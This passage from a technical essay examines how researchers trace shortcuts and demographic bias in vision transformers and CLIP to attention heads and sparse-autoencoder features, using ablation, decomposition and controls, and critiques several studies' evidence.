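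The fraction α also depends on which images researchers choose. A probe trained and tested on photographs in which gender is easy to see will score close to 100%, as the one on the vision-language models did, but that score is little evidence of how accurate the probe would be on blurred or distant figures.

If a linear probe trained on enough data can't read sex or race from the class token just before a linear classifier, the classifier's scores don't clearly separate the groups on these images either. The classifier's logit is a weighted sum of the same coordinates, so the probe could have learned it. A failed probe at an earlier layer is weaker evidence, because later layers can extract an attribute that a linear probe misses.

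The model may rely on the attribute even when a linear probe finds no difference at the last layer. The single working coordinate in the erased disease model above equals the disease value minus 0.6 times the sex value. It averages zero for both men and women, so a linear probe for sex would find no difference in the averages. But changing only the sex value from −1 to +1 lowers the coordinate by 1.2 and the logit by 2.4.

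## Can a shortcut be traced to attention heads or internal features?

Erasure removes an attribute from a whole layer, regardless of which component put it there. To narrow the search, researchers alter one component at a time and measure how the output changes. They usually test attention heads, because a Base vision transformer has only 144 of them. If one head carried all the hair information a gender classifier uses, researchers could measure the classifier's reliance on hair by switching that head off, without editing photographs. Most of the evidence comes from task models, and it suggests that few heads are that specialised.

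### Zeroing, averaging and swapping

Ablation means switching off a component and measuring how the model's output changes. Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to the head's average over many images. Activation swapping runs the model on two images and copies the head's output from one run into the other.

These operations can give quite different results for the same head. Suppose a gender classifier's logit for "female" is the sum of two heads' contributions. A hair head contributes 1.4 for long hair and 0.6 for short hair, and a face head contributes 0.5 for a particular person. Half of all photographs show long hair, so the hair head's average is 1.0. For a photograph of this person with long hair, the results are:

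| Change to the hair head | Its contribution | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean ablation | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Swap with a short-haired photograph | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Zero ablation lowers the logit by 1.4, but 0.6 of that drop doesn't depend on hair length, because the head contributes at least that much for every photograph. Swapping isolates the 0.8 difference between long and short hair, but only if the two photographs differ in nothing else that the head responds to. Image editing has the same weakness. Mean ablation needs no matched pair, but it compares the photograph with an average one rather than comparing long hair with short hair.

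### Splitting CLIP's output into heads

Because of the residual connections, the final class token is a sum. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this to split CLIP's image vector into a starting vector, the contributions of the feed-forward networks and the contributions of single heads. One head contributes

c = Σ_i P α_i W z_i

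Here z_i is token i as it enters the layer, α_i is the attention weight the class token gives it, and W combines the head's value and output matrices. P projects the result into CLIP's shared image-text space. Unlike an attention map, the formula includes what the head copies from each token.

CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its vector with the vectors of captions such as "An image of a nurse". Apart from a rescaling, the comparison is a dot product, so each head's part of the score is the dot product of its contribution c with the caption's vector. The score from a linear classifier on the class token of an ordinary vision transformer can be split in the same way. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) points out that this formula doesn't directly apply to transformers that restrict attention to windows, such as Swin.

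Researchers measure a head's direct effect by replacing its term in this sum with its average. This changes nothing else in the model, because the later layers have already run. If they instead alter the head while the model is running, later layers receive the altered output and may respond to it. Gandelsman and colleagues measured direct effects and found them concentrated in the last four attention layers. Replacing every feed-forward network's term with its average lowered a Large model's ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Early layers still matter because they supply the content that the late heads pass on.

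The TextSpan algorithm uses 3,498 sentences describing images to identify what each late head contributes. It picks the sentence whose direction explains the most variation in a head's output, removes that direction and repeats the search. The top sentences described shapes for one head, colours for another and places for a third.

They then tested the labels on Waterbirds, where the background is the shortcut. They picked out the heads whose sentences described locations and replaced their contributions with averages. Accuracy in the worst group of bird and background changed as follows:

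| CLIP model | No ablation | Best of five random sets of 10 heads | Location heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| Large | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% |
| Huge | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% |

CLIP clearly relied on information carried by the location heads. But in the Large model, ablating a random set of heads recovered 10 of the 25 points, so an ablation result without such a control would make the location heads look more specific than they are.

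### Gender heads in CLIP

*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) applied the same decomposition to gender and age. Its task model, a Large CLIP model, assigned 25,416 photographs of people to 42 occupations. Without ablation, the model labelled 78.2% of the female doctors and 39.4% of the male doctors "nurse".

To choose heads, they averaged each head's contribution over all photographs of one occupation and compared this average with text vectors for the occupation and for demographic terms such as "female person" or "elderly". A head became a candidate if it aligned clearly more with one demographic term than with the others and also aligned somewhat with the occupation. They set a threshold for each condition.

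They measured bias with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 if predicted occupations are unrelated to the attribute to 1 if the association is as strong as possible. The control ablated random heads from the same layers, in ten draws:

| Attribute and measure | No ablation | Selected heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, V (4 heads) | 0.381 | 0.362 | 0.381 |
| Gender, accuracy | 64.30% | 64.72% | 64.16% |
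| Age, V (3 heads) | 0.224 | 0.222 | 0.226 |
| Age, accuracy | 64.30% | 64.50% | 63.87% |

Gender bias fell by only 5% overall, but the change was much larger for doctors. Switching off one head in the last layer lowered V for that class from 0.399 to 0.237, and switching off all four heads lowered it to 0.212. With all four off, the share of female doctors the model recognised rose from 13.4% to 29.6%, and the share of male doctors rose from 37.2% to 38.3%.

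Yasser and colleagues attribute 87% of the reduction for doctors to that head. But two of the other heads each lowered V by more than 0.04 when ablated separately, so the separate reductions add up to more than the combined reduction. No head therefore has a fixed share, which makes the 87% figure less informative than it looks.

Overall accuracy didn't fall, but accuracy for nurses dropped by 5.4 points, apparently because the model had been right about some nurses only by treating being female as a sign of nursing. Of the 19 occupations with significant gender bias, 11 improved and 7 got worse. Yasser and colleagues therefore present ablation as a diagnostic test, not a way to debias the model.

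The selection of heads was somewhat circular. The team tried 2,400 pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that gave the lowest V without a loss of accuracy, measured on the same photographs as the final result. Each pair of thresholds defines a set of heads, so the search compared sets of heads, although the team replies that it chose thresholds rather than heads. The random control had no such search. The reduction of 0.019 is more than nine times the standard deviation of the random draws, so I don't expect selection to explain all of it. A test on new photographs would show how much of the reduction remains.

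Ablating the heads selected for age made almost no difference. Guards had the largest age gap, and the model recognised 44.8% of the older guards, of whom there were only 29, both before and after ablation. Information about age may be spread over many heads, or the text vectors for age may poorly match how CLIP represents age in images. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

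### Heads whose names mislead

Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, looked for shortcut heads using images that go against the usual association, such as a land bird on water. They compared the heads that contributed most when CLIP was wrong with those that contributed most when it was right, and suspected the heads that stood out in the errors, rather than choosing heads by their text labels. Whether they zeroed or averaged these heads made no difference in their tests, although *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites other work in which the choice changed the result.

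On generated pictures of workers, a Base model's accuracy for men and women differed by 74.0 points in the ten most biased occupations. Ablating heads chosen by their text labels reduced this gap to 42.2 points, and the new method reduced it to 10.0. The new method also strengthened heads that help recognise the occupation, so ablation alone doesn't account for its larger reduction. Gaps picked for being extreme tend to shrink after almost any change to the model. Over all occupations, the gap fell from 16.3 points to 11.0 with the label-based ablation and to 9.4 with the new method.

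Yeo and colleagues' follow-up on Waterbirds shows how easily a head can be mislabeled. The suspect heads looked like background heads, but when CLIP had to name the background instead of the bird, ablating them did much less damage than ablating a different head. Ablating them also had little effect when CLIP had to name both. The researchers conclude that these heads encode the *association* between bird and background, which a list of matching sentences wouldn't distinguish from the background itself. They found no such separation for gender.

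A head that TextSpan matches with "A photo of a woman" could be responding to hair, make-up or clothing that is more common among women in the training pictures. Mean-ablating the head removes all of these together. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) notes that CLIP has learned far more concepts than it has heads, so each head has to encode several.

### Sparse autoencoders

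A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that looks for finer units than heads. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long learned list. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses this version:

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is a token's activation at one layer and b is a learned offset. The matrix W_enc computes a score for each feature, and TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. W_dec turns the remaining scores back into an activation x̂, and training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. Each learned feature is therefore a direction (a column of W_dec) with a number z_i that measures how strongly it is present in the token. To ablate the feature, researchers set z_i to zero or to its typical value.

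Training doesn't guarantee that a feature matches one thing in the world. Take an activation of (3, 4) with b = 0, where the first coordinate stands for long hair and the second for bright lighting. The list contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and W_enc holds the same three directions. Their scores are 3, 4 and 5. If k = 1, the autoencoder keeps only the third and reconstructs 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Someone looking at the images might call this feature "studio portrait", although hair and lighting are separate in the model's own coordinates.

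The residual replacement model links such features across layers. Its authors trained autoencoders on every layer of a supervised vision transformer, CLIP and DINOv2, and people described about 6,600 features by looking at the images and patches that activated them most. Early features responded to colours and lines, and later ones to objects and their parts. To find the features behind one prediction, the method estimates how much an earlier feature u affects the output through a later feature d:

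importance ≈ (slope of the logit with respect to d) × (slope of d with respect to u) × (u − u′)

where u′ is the median value of u over the dataset. If graffiti has a value of 2 in this picture and a median of 0, and the slopes are 1.5 and 0.4, its importance is 1.5 × 0.4 × 2 = 1.2. The estimate inherits the problems of gradients, including saturation, so a later ablation has to check it.

For a picture of a freight car, the last layers of the supervised transformer combined features for a container, a wheel and graffiti. Graffiti often appears on freight cars in ImageNet, but it doesn't make something a freight car. Ablating one such feature for each of seven classes with known shortcuts made the model better at distinguishing pictures of the class from pictures that contain only the shortcut cue. The AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.8%. A method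 that analyses the whole training set of each class reached an AUC of 0.917.

This is good evidence that the classifier relied on those features, and that a feature found in one picture mattered in others. It is weaker evidence that the method can discover shortcuts, since the team already knew which classes had one and chose a picture that contained it. They also didn't ablate other features as a control. The method averages each feature over all tokens, which makes the explanation shorter but dilutes a cue confined to one or two patches.

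### Testing a name

People write the feature descriptions, and the residual replacement model's developers concede that these are partly subjective. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats each feature as a hypothesis to test by intervention.

Suppose the images that most strongly activate a feature in a gender classifier all show neckties. Nearly everyone who wears a tie also wears a collar, so the feature may respond to collars instead. Testing it on photographs of open collars and of ties over T-shirts would distinguish the two. Ablating the feature would then show whether the prediction relies on the information it carries. Without the photographs, a researcher could ablate the feature and wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on neckties. Ablation is still needed because the classifier may ignore a feature even if its cue has been correctly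 identified.

### Finding shortcut patches without labels

In *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025) start from clusters of images instead of heads or features. They fine-tuned Base-size vision transformers on three tasks with a known shortcut. In a skin cancer dataset, half of the benign training images showed coloured bandages, but only 10 of the 2,000 malignant ones did. In knee X-rays, letters marking left or right appeared mostly in images of healthy knees. The third shortcut was the Chinese watermark on many ImageNet pictures of cartons.

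Their method averages each image's last-layer patch tokens and sorts the images into two clusters. From the 20 most typical images of each cluster, it selects the patches whose attention keys are farthest from those of the other cluster. A vision-language model describes these patches and a language model summarises the descriptions. A formula then picks the cluster more likely to contain a shortcut, for example because almost all its images have the same label and the classifier is confidently wrong about the exceptions. Finally, the method drops similar patches from new images and retrains the last layer. Accuracy in the worst group was:

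| Shortcut | Before | Patches dropped | Last layer also retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandages | 51.7% | 61.0% | 74.7% |
| Letters on knee X-rays | 37.3% | 80.0% | 81.7% |
| Watermarks | 69.0% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

The middle column is the most useful for judging whether a classifier relies on a shortcut, because the classifier is unchanged in that column. For the knee X-rays, the method dropped patches from every image with a letter and from no image without one. Accuracy more than doubled, so that classifier evidently relied on the letters.

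In a user study, 50 people read the summaries and picked a description of the real shortcut 91.2% of the time, compared with 51.3% by guessing, but they knew that a shortcut existed. The automatic version always picks one of the two clusters, so it would present a possible shortcut even for a model without one. The study included no such models, so it couldn't measure how often this misleads people.

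In a classifier trained on celebrity photographs, the method picked out neckties, shirt collars and jewellery. Kuhn and colleagues confirmed from the dataset's labels that these cues were correlated with the classes. Yet the classifier was more than 90% accurate even in its worst group, so it may hardly rely on them.

A diffuse cue, such as a difference in exposure, could easily separate the two clusters but would cause trouble later in the procedure. No small set of patches would contain it, so removing it would mean removing the whole image.

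### One head and the corner of an X-ray

In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) studied a suspicious head through its attention weights and then by ablation, but their evidence doesn't support their conclusion. They gave 200 chest X-rays from a Covid-19 collection to a Base vision transformer trained on ImageNet, not on X-rays. On the first X-ray they examined, a head in layer 8 put 0.346 of its attention on a single patch with an annotation in the top left corner. The largest weight of any other head was 0.124.

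They divided the head's average attention in the top left corner (3 × 3 patches) by that in the centre (6 × 6 patches), and called an image affected if the ratio exceeded 2. This was true of 123 images (62%). They also report that the affected and unaffected images differ significantly in this ratio, which is uninformative because the ratio defines the groups. The first X-ray was also an extreme case. Across the affected images, each corner patch received 0.0164 of the attention on average, so all nine together received about 15%.

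Next they painted over the corner with realistic texture. The head's attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. Its attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in the affected images and stayed about the same (0.99) in the others. The corner's content therefore influences where this head attends, but it is less certain that the text itself does. Attention to the corner must have fallen in at least 35 of the unaffected images too, and the affected corners had more contrast but no more edges than the others. Painting over a corner without text would have been a useful control.

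A head in an ImageNet model cannot have learned a hospital's annotations as a shortcut for disease. It may respond to contrast anywhere, or the corner may hold one of the high-norm tokens that store information about the whole image. To see whether the head affects a diagnosis, Muhumuza and Kalenzi ablated it in a transformer that someone else had fine-tuned on X-rays:

| Heads ablated | All labels changed | Affected images | Other images | p |
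|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 head | 5.0% | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| Layer 8 head and two more | 10.0% | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

In a second fine-tuned classifier, ablating the head changed only one label in 200. Muhumuza and Kalenzi infer that the annotation signal is present but encoded redundantly, so other components supply it when heads are ablated. They argue that tests of the model's output cannot detect such a shortcut.

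The simpler explanation is that these classifiers don't rely on the annotation. A large attention weight doesn't imply a large contribution, and nobody measured what this head contributes to the diagnosis. Muhumuza and Kalenzi don't report whether the head still attends to the corner in the two classifiers they ablated. It did in models they fine-tuned themselves, but on only 200 images. The two additional heads are unlikely to carry the same signal. They were chosen because their attention was concentrated, not because it went to the corner, and neither gave any patch an attention weight above 0.1.

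The test was also small. The 5.0% amounts to six affected images and four others, so the difference is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way. The test also had no control that ablated random heads, so 5% may be no more than ablating any head would produce.

### Backups and counterweights

Redundancy is still possible, because other components can compensate for an ablated one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer of a language model increased the effect of another layer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this compensation, called self-repair, as the gap between a head's direct effect on the logit and the observed change when the head is ablated. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

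*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that much of this apparent repair is opposition that already exists in the intact model. Some later component pushes against the head, and when the head disappears, so does the push. The two mechanisms can produce the same drop:

| Mechanism | Head | Later component, before | Later component, after ablation | Drop in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0.5 | 0 | +0.3 | 0.2 |
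| Counterweight | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |

Suppose the head's 0.5 comes from an annotation, and the backup gets its information from the same annotation. Painting over the text then also removes the backup's input, so the logit falls by the full 0.5. With a counterweight, the logit falls by 0.2, which is the annotation's net effect. If the counterweight were −0.5, the text would have no net effect, and the model would not rely on it however strongly the head responded.

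Removing the text from the image takes the information from all heads at once, so redundancy can't mask the effect as it can when heads are removed. Muhumuza and Kalenzi already had images with the text painted over, but they used them only to re-measure the attention of one head in the ImageNet model, and did not run the fine-tuned classifiers on them. If the diagnoses changed more than after painting over an equally large corner without text, the classifiers would rely on the annotation, and redundancy would be a good explanation for the ablation result. If the diagnoses stayed the same, there would be no shortcut to trace, at least on these images. This is an ordinary test of the output, and redundant encoding doesn't generally hide a shortcut from such tests.

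Research on misleading words in images works in the opposite order, starting with a known shortcut and then searching for the heads responsible. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) gives the example of a cat that CLIP classifies as a goose because the word "Goose" is written on the picture. *Dyslexify* (2025) uses attention weights to find the heads that add the written word to the class token, then ablates only what they add there. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) describes attention weights as an increasingly noisy criterion in deeper models and instead estimates each head's causal effect. If either search picks the wrong heads, researchers can tell because CLIP still classifies the cat as a goose after the intervention.
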